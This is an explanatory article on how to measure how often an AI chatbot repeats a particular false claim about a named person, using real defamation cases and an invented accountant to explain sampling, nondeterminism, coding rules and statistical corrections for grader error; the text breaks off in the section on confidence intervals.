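# Auditing how often a model asserts a specific falsehood about a named person or organisation

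## What it means to ask how often a model repeats a falsehood

An assertion-rate audit measures how often an AI chatbot makes one particular false statement (the target claim) about one named person or organisation (the subject). The auditor writes down the target claim, repeatedly asks the chatbot questions about the subject, and counts the answers that present the claim as true. The method applies to chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text which words tend to follow others and then write answers piece by piece.

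Chatbots have made false accusations against real people since at least 2023. Binns and Edwards (2024) describe several cases in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. OpenAI's ChatGPT named the Australian mayor Brian Hood as a guilty party in a bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower. It accused an American law professor, Jonathan Turley, of sexual harassment with no apparent basis, and a Georgia radio host of an embezzlement that never happened. Some of these cases led to lawsuits.

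In a later case from Norway, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to the incident record summarised in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), ChatGPT answered that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The killings never happened, but Euronews (2025) reported that the answer correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. The digital rights group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf and published a screenshot after removing the date. OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

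The screenshot is evidence that ChatGPT produced that answer once, but it doesn't show whether other people who typed the same prompt would have received the same answer.

In an invented example, Colin Averdale is an accountant with a small practice in Leicester who has never faced a criminal charge. A prospective client asks a chatbot "Who is Colin Averdale?" and reads that he was convicted of fraud for stealing from his clients. The prospective client takes a screenshot and hires someone else. When Averdale hears of this, he asks the same question several times, but gets only bland answers about tax advice and never sees the accusation. The screenshot is genuine, and the provider may not have fixed anything in between, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The target claim in an audit would be "Colin Averdale has a criminal conviction for fraud".

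### How one question can bring different answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. If x stands for everything that precedes the answer and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the answer's tokens, the probability of a whole answer y is the product of the individual draws:

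P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer about Averdale might open with "Colin Averdale is an accountant who". The most likely next token could be "runs" or "specialises", but words that lead towards a scandal also have some probability, because the training text contains many news stories about accountants in court. Once the answer contains "convicted", a date, a court and a sentence become likely too, because stories about convictions usually include them. One unlucky draw near the start can therefore be enough to produce a detailed false accusation, so the detail is poor evidence that a source lies behind it.

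*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, was asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and told to respond only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong. Anyone who stopped after the first attempt could have truthfully reported that the model gave "03-07", but would not have known that the next attempt would produce a different date.

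Several things change the probabilities, and an auditor has to fix or record each of them. One is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the next token in an answer can be either a harmless one, with a probability of 90%, or a damaging one, with a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the damaging token one time in ten. At 0.6 it does so about one time in forty. At zero it always picks the likeliest token, so the damaging one never appears, but it would appear every time if it were the likelier of the two. A test at temperature zero therefore tends to show a falsehood either always or never, and can overstate or understate how often it appears at other temperatures. *Intelligence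 Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares models, specifies zero for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models (those that write out working before they answer), unless the developer recommends another value. Those choices are sensible for ranking models, but an auditor who wants to know what the public reads needs the settings that the public gets.

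A model usually receives more text than the user's question before it answers. A provider or app developer can put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, at the start of every conversation. An instruction to admit ignorance should make the model more likely to say "I don't know" and less likely to guess, but it may still guess, as the DeepSeek birthdays example shows.

Web search adds the text of retrieved pages to the model's context. This may matter more than any other setting for a private person who appears little in the training data. After the Holmen incident, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it searches for information about people when a user asks who they are, and Euronews reported that the murder story then stopped appearing. Search could also make a falsehood more likely to appear if a retrieved page contained it.

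Earlier turns of a conversation can also affect how often a model repeats a falsehood. Holmen had entered his question "amongst a string of other prompts", according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, so his answer may have come from a different distribution than a stranger's would in a new conversation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) gives experimental evidence that a model's own earlier words can lead it into further errors. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number and then supported the answer with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. The model could often recognise such explanations as wrong when shown them alone in a separate session. On the study's yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time committed to an answer in the first token more than 95% of the time. Both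 models are old now, and reasoning models at least have a chance to correct an early mistake before they answer. But each answer still depends on the tokens before it, so auditors start a new conversation for every question unless they are studying long conversations.

### The assertion rate

With the model, the settings and the prompt all fixed, every possible answer has some probability. An answer is an assertion if it presents the target claim as true of the subject. The assertion rate for prompt x is the total probability of all such answers:

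p(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every answer y that asserts the target claim

The sum has far too many terms to compute because a model can assert the same claim in many ways. One answer might refer to a fraud conviction, another to a prison term for stealing from clients, and each can appear in any number of different paragraphs. The auditor therefore estimates the rate by sampling. They put the prompt to the model in n fresh conversations, count the k answers that assert the claim, and report k/n with a confidence interval to show the uncertainty due to chance.

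People don't all type the same question, so most audits need a prompt set, a list of wordings with a weight for each. If the weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1, the assertion rate for the set is the weighted average:

p(set) = w₁p(x₁) + w₂p(x₂) + … + wₘp(xₘ)

The rate this formula gives depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a neutral question has an assertion rate of zero and a leading question has a rate of 20%. With equal weights, the combined rate is 10%. If the leading question makes up only one in a hundred of the questions, the rate is 0.2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing the weights. The right weights depend on the audit's purpose. An auditor who wants to describe what Averdale's clients read would weight the wordings by how often clients type them, while one who wants to find the conditions that produce the accusation might weight them all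 equally.

### Four meanings of "the model says it"

Suppose a local newspaper prints the client's screenshot under the headline "Chatbot says accountant is a fraudster". Readers could take the headline to mean that the chatbot can produce the accusation, that it does so often, that it does so however the question is worded, or that many people have read the accusation. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

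Ability is the easiest of them to establish. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats it as obvious that a model which gives every string of text some positive probability must produce falsehoods with some positive probability. By the same reasoning, such a model can accuse Averdale, the newspaper's editor or anyone else of fraud. Commercial services narrow the range somewhat, for instance by discarding the least likely tokens before sampling or by blocking particular names. Even so, a model can make so many claims about so many people that showing it can make a particular one tells us little.

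The screenshot adds a little evidence about the rate. If the client asked one question, once, and got the accusation, the rate for that prompt is unlikely to be one in a billion. But the answers that reach newspapers aren't a random sample, because very many people ask chatbots about themselves and their acquaintances, and those who get a dull answer don't publish it. A claim that appears once in ten thousand answers will still end up in a screenshot if enough people ask, and that screenshot will look the same as one of a claim that appears every time.

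The assertion rate is how often the model makes the accusation in response to a stated prompt, and only repeated sampling can measure it. Finding out which wordings produce the accusation means comparing that rate between prompts. "Who is Colin Averdale?" leaves the model free to talk about tax. "What was Colin Averdale convicted of?" presupposes a conviction, so an answer that accepts the premise is weaker evidence of what an ordinary client would see. Differences between wordings also matter in practice. Binns and Edwards discuss a website that published an invented quotation attributed to Binns, probably the output of a chatbot. They note that winning damages from the website would not prevent the chatbot from producing the falsehood again in response to other prompts.

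Exposure is the number of answers containing the target claim that real people received. It depends on the assertion rate and on how many people ask. An outside auditor can measure only the rate, because the provider holds the logs. Even a very low rate can reach many readers if the question is common, whereas a 50% rate harms nobody if no one types that wording. Few people will ever ask about Averdale, but those who do are likely to be clients, lenders and employers, so even a handful of false answers could do him considerable harm.

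The headline shows that the chatbot can produce the accusation, but leaves the other three matters open. Averdale's own failed attempts don't settle them either, because he could get a few harmless answers whether the rate is zero or one that should worry him.

### Why a general benchmark cannot supply the rate

Developers and testing firms publish "hallucination rates" for models. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a confident, plausible falsehood. An audit would take much less work if one of these rates could replace the assertion rate.

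One widely reported figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed for Artificial Analysis. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. They are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers, and each has a short, exact answer such as a date or a number. In the published design the model has no web search, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

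incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of guesses among the questions that the model could not answer correctly, so correct answers are left out of the formula. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

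The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra did not get right, not among all the answers it gave. Argon got about 48% of the questions right, so its 4% applies to the remaining 52%, and it answered roughly 2% of the whole test wrongly. A model that knows little can also get a low rate by declining to answer. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

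Even if the client had been using Astra, we could infer almost nothing about Averdale from the 59%. The figure might be a reason to audit Astra before Argon, since a model that guesses about obscure law and chemistry may well guess about obscure people. But it is an average over thousands of questions, none about him and each asked once. An average of 50% could come from a model that guesses wrongly half the time on every question, or from one that always guesses wrongly on half the questions and never on the rest. Jackson and colleagues justify asking each question only once by showing that a model's overall score barely changes across ten repetitions. That is a good reason to trust the average, but it doesn't establish the rate for any single question.

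Error rates can differ greatly between names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports tests on questions about scientists, each with a right candidate and a wrong one. One Claude model erred on 17% of the questions in which the wrong candidate was more famous, and on 34% of the others. This split used only one property of the names, and an audit of one person splits the questions much more finely.

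A benchmark also counts all wrong answers equally. It would count the three invented birthdays as three errors out of three, while an audit for the date "03-07" would count one assertion out of three. Averdale's complaint is about one accusation, and a model could get his age, his university and the name of his firm wrong without ever making it. So a model with a 4% hallucination rate may make the accusation in most of its answers about him, and a model with a 59% rate may never make it.

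A model's hallucination rate depends on the test, even when it is meant to describe the model in general. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% in September, on the earlier question set. A month later, on the revised set, it was 4%. The firm had removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and it gives no cause for Argon's drop. The rate can also change with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Rates from different tests can differ even more. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, before the company revised the figure again. On AA-Omniscience, the same model's rate was about 50%.

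*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, and treats accuracy about the world as a separate problem, factuality. By that definition, a model that repeated a false news story about Averdale from its training data would not be hallucinating. The distinction helps developers, because the two faults need different fixes. But the client reads the same accusation in either case, and the assertion rate counts both.

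## Deciding which answers assert the claim

If an auditor asks a chatbot about Colin Averdale 1,000 times, hardly any of the answers will contain the exact words "Colin Averdale has a criminal conviction for fraud". Some will include the conviction but qualify it with "apparently". Others will mention an investigation, or a different man with the same name. The auditor should decide which of these count as asserting the claim, and write the decisions down, before collecting any answers. Someone who reads the answers first can easily, even unintentionally, choose rules that make the rate look high or low.

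### Turning the falsehood into rules

The table sorts 1,000 invented answers under two possible rules. The narrow rule counts only answers that state the conviction as fact. The broad rule also counts answers that hedge it or attribute it to someone else.

| Kind of answer | Example | Answers | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "He has a 2019 conviction for fraud." | 8 | counts | counts |
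| Hedged assertion | "He appears to have a conviction for fraud." | 6 | no | counts |
| Attributed assertion | "Some reports say he has a fraud conviction." | 10 | no | counts |
| Related accusation | "Police investigated him for stealing from clients." | 16 | no | no |
| Denial | "I found no sign of any conviction." | 12 | no | no |
| True statement about a namesake | "Another Colin Averdale, a builder in Leeds, has a fraud conviction." | 3 | no | no |
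| Refusal | "I don't have information about this person." | 145 | no | no |
| None of these | "He advises small firms on tax." | 800 | no | no |

On the same answers, the narrow rule gives a rate of 0.8% and the broad rule gives 2.4%. The broad rule is the better guide to harm, because any of the first three examples would probably put off a prospective client. The narrow rule leaves less room for argument about which answers count. An auditor can use either as the main rule if they choose it before sampling, and can publish the count for every category so that readers can apply their own rule.

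Answers that use the phrase "some reports say" need particular care when the chatbot has web search. If such reports exist, the answer describes them accurately but still repeats the falsehood. If none exist, the answer adds a second falsehood by claiming that they do.

The 16 answers that allege only an investigation don't assert a conviction. Counting them would raise the rate to 4%, but it would also change the claim under audit. An auditor who also cares about investigations can define a second target claim and measure its rate separately.

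The namesake rule matters because a chatbot can make a false accusation out of true facts. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how this happens when a system confuses one person or company with another. The example in the table distinguishes the two men, so it does not accuse the accountant. An answer that gave the builder's conviction to "Colin Averdale, who runs a practice in Leicester" would be an assertion, even though somebody called Colin Averdale has that conviction. The rules should also cover an answer that gives only the name. One workable rule is to count such an answer as an assertion if the question had already identified the accountant.

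The auditor also needs a rule for answers that contain several kinds of statement. If an answer has nine accurate sentences about Averdale's career and a tenth that falsely reports a conviction, it should count as asserting the claim, because the accurate sentences don't cancel the false one. If the answer later withdraws the accusation, it fits better under denial.

### The same answers under two instructions

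In practice, language models do much of this sorting, and their results can depend heavily on how the rule is worded. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three small open models each answer 300 questions that had short reference answers. A person then marked each of the 900 answers as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail. Refusals, vague answers and true details missing from the reference did not count as hallucinations.

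Seven model graders marked the same answers under different instructions. The first instruction was to mark any claim that the reference did not support. The second matched the human grader's rule and made explicit that a detail does not contradict the reference just because the reference omits it. The human grader had marked 51% of the answers from one model, Mistral-7B, as hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked 99% of those answers under the first instruction and 59% under the second, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked 54% and 52%. A longer version of the second instruction, with more special cases, brought no consistent improvement.

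Even with the better instruction, the small model Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers, although it had passed a check on six simple cases. The three best graders disagreed with the human grader more often on longer answers, with disagreement rising from 4–5% on the shortest answers to 18–19% on the longest complete ones. Answers about people often run to several paragraphs, so an auditor should test a grader on real answers of that length rather than on one-line examples.

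### Showing that the claim is false

A grader in an assertion-rate audit has an easier job than those in the labelling study, because it only has to decide whether the answer presents the target claim as true of Averdale, not whether the claim is true. The auditor establishes once, beforehand, that the claim is false. If that is a mistake and Averdale does have a conviction, every assertion the audit counts as false is correct. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers even in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions.

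Some accusations are easy to disprove. If a chatbot claims that a man killed his sons, it is enough to show that the sons are alive. But no document certifies that someone has never committed fraud. The auditor can partly avoid this problem by choosing a target claim that would be on record if it were true. A conviction is recorded in court and police files, while cheating clients might leave no record.

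For Averdale, the file could hold a signed statement from him, a criminal record certificate, his entry in a professional register, and a log of searches in court records and newspapers. Each has gaps. For example, a basic certificate in England and Wales lists only unspent convictions, so it can't rule out an old one. If the chatbot's answers name a court and a year, the auditor can ask that court. The auditor can conclude only that these records, searched on these dates, show no conviction, and that a real one would very probably have appeared in them.

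*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) shows that a lack of evidence for a claim can be much more common than evidence against it. ChatGPT models had written 366 first-person entries, one for each day of the year, for a gift book about Renze's life, using a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. Another language model then compared the main story in each entry with her memoirs, talks and other records, and gave it one of four verdicts. It verified 12 stories and found that the records contradicted 19. In 227 others it found a real setting or person but no support for the scene, and in the remaining 108 it found no link to the records.

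96.7% of the stories failed verification, but the records disproved only 5.2%. Renze calls only the 5.2% "fabricated", since an event missing from her memoirs may still have happened. An audit of a damaging claim needs to make the same distinction, because an accusation that the auditor failed to confirm may still be true.

The subject's own account is also evidence. Renze settled four points herself, and her rulings took precedence over the records. For instance, the audit had listed claims about her education as a recurring falsehood, but she confirmed that they were true. Averdale has an interest in denying a conviction, so his statement needs supporting documents, but an auditor who never asked him could accept a false claim as true.

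Renze also tracked nine recurring false premises, including children she doesn't have, voyages as an ocean sailor and a car accident in adulthood. This comes close to auditing nine target claims about one person. For each premise, Renze fixed a text pattern, ran it over the audit's notes and counted the days that matched. Each pattern matched between two and five days, and together they matched 31 different days. Renze calls these counts ceilings, because a match shows only that the notes mention the theme, and nobody confirmed each match.

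A text search is a good way to find candidate answers, but someone still has to read them, as the published lists show. The five matches for the invented adult accident include 30 May, but that day's story is about a real accident in her teens, which the audit had verified. The counts can also be too low. The list for the sailing premise omits 11 December, although that day's entry describes her sailing across oceans and another table lists it under the same premise.

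### Checking the coders against each other

In blind double coding, two people apply the rules separately, without knowing which model, date or wording produced each answer. Software can also replace the subject's name with a placeholder, so that coders treat Averdale and any comparison names alike. Coders who know the source of an answer can label it differently. When Renze had new models rewrite 60 entries under three conditions, the agent that generated the rewrites also rated them, knowing which condition each came from. Renze discarded those ratings, and a blind rater later agreed with only 74% of them.

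The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which both coders chose the same label. Two coders who label at random will also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A second person in the labelling study coded 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90%. Kappa adjusts this figure for chance agreement, which is how often two coders would agree if each kept their own overall share of "yes" labels but assigned them at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement here was about 50%, so kappa was 0.81, which is high.

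Renze had two other models each re-rate 60 randomly chosen days of the memoir. The fully blind one agreed with the original audit on 59 of the 60 days about whether the records verified the story. The other had seen some of the original results, though none for the days it rated, and it agreed on 57. This supports the finding that almost nothing in the book could be verified. Agreement was lower on the four separate verdicts, at 82% and 63% of days. Renze gives no kappa for the yes-or-no question because the blind rater verified no story, and the formula then gives zero however well the raters agree.

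Renze also concludes that the share of contradicted stories held up when re-rated, but the published figures support this less strongly. In the partly exposed rater's sample, the original audit had marked two days as contradicted and the re-rater marked six, with only one day in common. They agreed on 54 of 60 days, or 90%, the same raw agreement as the two people in the labelling study. But kappa works out at only 0.21, because most of the agreement was on days neither had marked. Another blind rater, who saw only excerpts from Renze's records, found no contradictions in 60 of the original entries.

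A rare accusation against Averdale would pose the same problem. If almost every answer is harmless, two coders can agree on 99% of them and still disagree about most of the assertions. An auditor should therefore publish the full table of both coders' decisions and include plenty of borderline answers and likely assertions in the double-coded sample.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Reading 10,000 answers by hand is slow, so an auditor may give them to a model grader and have people label only a sample. The auditor then uses the sample to calculate how often the grader flags answers that assert the claim (the detection rate, d) and how often it flags answers that don't (the false-alarm rate, f).

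If r is the true assertion rate, flags come from a share r of answers at rate d, and from the remaining 1 − r at rate f:

flagged rate = r × d + (1 − r) × f = f + r × (d − f)

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by d − f gives the correction:

r = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its use in epidemiology, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

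If the grader has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and it flags 2% of the answers about Averdale, the corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. In 10,000 answers, about 112 would assert the claim, and the grader would flag about 101 of them. It would also flag about 99 of the other 9,888 answers, so nearly half of its 200 flags would be wrong.

If the false-alarm rate is 2% instead, the corrected rate is zero, because the grader would flag 200 of 10,000 answers even if none accused Averdale of anything. At 3%, the formula gives −1.1%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, set its estimates to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below the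 model's 3.2% false-alarm rate. An auditor who does this should also publish the negative figure, since a large one suggests that the false-alarm rate is wrong.

The flagged rate also puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate f, because by the first equation the flagged rate can't be lower than f if the grader does better than chance. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this fact on Slovakia's mass testing programme. It treated every positive result as potentially false to find the highest false-alarm rate that fitted the data from all 79 counties. Likewise, if a grader flags only 0.3% of a large batch of similar answers, its false-alarm rate on those answers is about 0.3% at most.

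### Why false alarms dominate when the claim is rare

False alarms affect Averdale's result much more than missed assertions do. If the detection rate were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%, but if the false-alarm rate were one percentage point higher, the corrected rate would fall to zero. This is because the grader can raise a false alarm on any of the 9,888 answers that don't assert the claim, while it can miss an assertion only in the 112 that do. Lee and colleagues show that uncorrected rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. With this grader, the switch happens at a true rate of about 9%.

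The auditor knows d and f only from a sample, and that uncertainty belongs in the confidence interval. If n is the number of graded answers, q the flagged rate, m₀ the number of hand-labelled answers without the claim and m₁ the number with it, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² d(1 − d)/m₁] ÷ (d − f)²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the grader. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 5 of 500 answers that people had labelled harmless, and correctly flagged 90 of 100 that they had labelled assertions. If the auditor treated these two rates as exact, the 95% interval for Averdale would run from 0.8% to 1.4%. Including all three terms widens it to 0.1% to 2.1%. The false-alarm rate accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance, so grading another million answers would hardly narrow the interval.

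Even that interval is a little optimistic. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's simple version is known to perform poorly. For the same numbers, the adjusted interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to 2.0%, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the chatbot never makes the accusation.

Epidemiologists met this problem early in the coronavirus pandemic. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn that estimates for a rare disease can be highly sensitive to uncertainty about a test's error rates. A Stanford team found that 1.5% of the people it tested in Santa Clara County, California, were positive, and gave an interval of 0.7% to 1.8% for the infection rate. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate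 from the Stanford study* (2020) gave a wider interval, 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly because the test's error rates could vary between laboratories. A reanalysis cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* put the test's false-alarm rate between 0.2% and 1.2%, and the infection rate between 0% and 2.1%.

A small validation sample can make the correction almost useless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

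The hand-labelled answers also have to resemble those in the audit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that the same grader's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53 percentage points on one model's answers, but by only 18 on the other's. Measuring the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for both models can make the worse model look better, with an interval that makes the result seem conclusive. An auditor who compares two chatbots therefore needs hand-labelled answers from each.

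Earlier work in the same session can also change a grader's behaviour. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. The models' false-alarm rates were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower when their context already held a completed check and repair of another solution. It is safest to grade every answer in a fresh session and to measure the grader's error rates the same way.

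Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the hand-labelling effort according to which error contributes more uncertainty. For Averdale, the best split under the variance formula is about 29 harmless answers for every assertion. But when the claim is this rare, it is usually less work for people to read all 200 flagged answers. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm about 101 assertions. Dividing by the 90% detection rate gives 1.1% again, now with an interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.4%. The auditor still needs real assertions to estimate the detection rate, and these are scarce. The auditor could collect more with leading questions, but those answers may state the conviction more plainly than answers to neutral questions do, and the grader may miss more of the answers that hedge.

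## Estimating the rate for one fixed prompt

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot "Who is Colin Averdale?" in 200 new conversations, and six of the answers report the fraud conviction. The estimated assertion rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. Another 200 answers would probably give a different count, so the auditor must also estimate how far the true rate could be from 3%. The calculations below assume that the coders labelled every answer correctly.

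If every answer has the same probability p of being an assertion, and no answer affects any other, the number of assertions in n answers follows the binomial distribution:

P(k assertions) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers assert the falsehood. The average count is np, and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). With a true rate of 3%, samples of 200 answers contain six assertions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so a count of four or eight would be unremarkable. If Averdale asked five times himself at that rate, he had an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of seeing only answers without the falsehood.

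### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

One answer is not enough to estimate the rate, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. A served model (one that a provider runs and users reach over the internet) can still give different answers to the same request. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports 120 temperature-zero answers from each of three models, 20 for each of six scenarios. GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33.

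Token probabilities for the same prompt can vary between requests, mainly because of how servers group requests, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The token probabilities in an answer about Averdale therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that successive requests often run on different hardware, and shows GPT-4.1's token probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuating over two weeks.

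These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were identical. An answer about Averdale could split in the same way between "runs a practice" and "was convicted". The assertion rate at temperature zero can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the auditor still has to sample.

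At ordinary temperatures, rounding probably matters much less than random sampling for a rare accusation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and the largest effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Many current models don't offer temperature zero. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model accessed through a particular service. Eight rejected temperature zero. Another four, all running Google models, accepted the value but didn't use it. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, the model ignores custom temperatures, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the parameter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release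 notes* (2026), setting a temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

That left Claude Haiku 4.5, which Suzuki used through two services. Suzuki ran each of 70 prompts five times a day, asking the models to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a requirement. On the first day, Haiku's verdict changed between runs on four prompts through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's. The full text changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic and on two through Amazon. Suzuki works for a company that sells a system designed to avoid such variation, but the result fits what Thinking Machines Lab found. An auditor should therefore name the service as well as the model, since the rate may differ between services.

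### What independence requires

The binomial formula requires that the answers be independent, not that every request meet identical conditions. If each request goes at random to one of several servers with slightly different rates, the answers are still independent, and p is the average over the servers. The answers are no longer independent when something affects several requests together, such as a memory of earlier questions, a stored reply or a fault that lasts an hour.

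Starting a new conversation keeps earlier questions out of the model's input only if the service doesn't carry them over. In a chat app, the auditor should turn off memory and clear any saved personal instructions, or use a new account. An API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, usually passes on only what the program sends. But in November 2026 Anthropic introduced a test feature that keeps a conversation on its server, so later requests need to include only the new messages. An auditor using it would have to open a new thread for every question.

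The auditor also has to rule out cached replies. Some software stores a complete answer and returns it when the same question arrives again. In the worst case, 200 requests would return one answer 200 times, and the true sample size would be one. Prompt caching is a much smaller problem because the provider stores only calculations about the start of the prompt, and the model still generates a new answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that reusing these calculations can alter the text at temperature zero even when the server handles one request at a time. Suzuki found a link between prompt caching and variation only through Google's Gemini API, and none through the two OpenAI routes.

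A fixed seed can also make a sample unreliable. The seed, which some services let users set, is a number that determines the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not the numerical differences between servers. If the auditor sends the same seed with all 200 requests, the answers will depend on the same random draws and so won't be independent. The auditor should leave the seed unset or change it for each request.

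Time is harder to control. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but on one or two of the 70 prompts the second day's verdict differed from the first day's. The model's name had not changed. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which tested answers about bird flu, left 60 seconds between repeats of a prompt. Such a gap may keep repeats out of the same batch, but it can't reveal a difference between Monday and Tuesday. An auditor who wants more than a snapshot should spread the 200 requests over several days, in random order if there are other prompts to test. (Changes over months need a separate design.)

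The auditor can check the collected answers for signs of dependence. At ordinary temperatures, two long answers that match word for word suggest a cached reply. Such matches don't suggest caching at temperature zero, where a model may repeat itself anyway. In the exercise study, Gemini gave only two different texts in 20 attempts at one scenario. The auditor can also split the 200 answers into ten consecutive blocks of 20 and compare the number of assertions in each. If the answers were independent, the chance of all six assertions falling in the same block would be about 1 in 200,000. But six assertions are too few to reveal milder clustering, so collecting the answers carefully protects independence better than testing for it afterwards.

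### A range for the true rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would include the true rate in at least, or roughly, 95% of repeated audits. The method in most introductory textbooks uses the normal distribution. With p̂ = k/n as the observed rate, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

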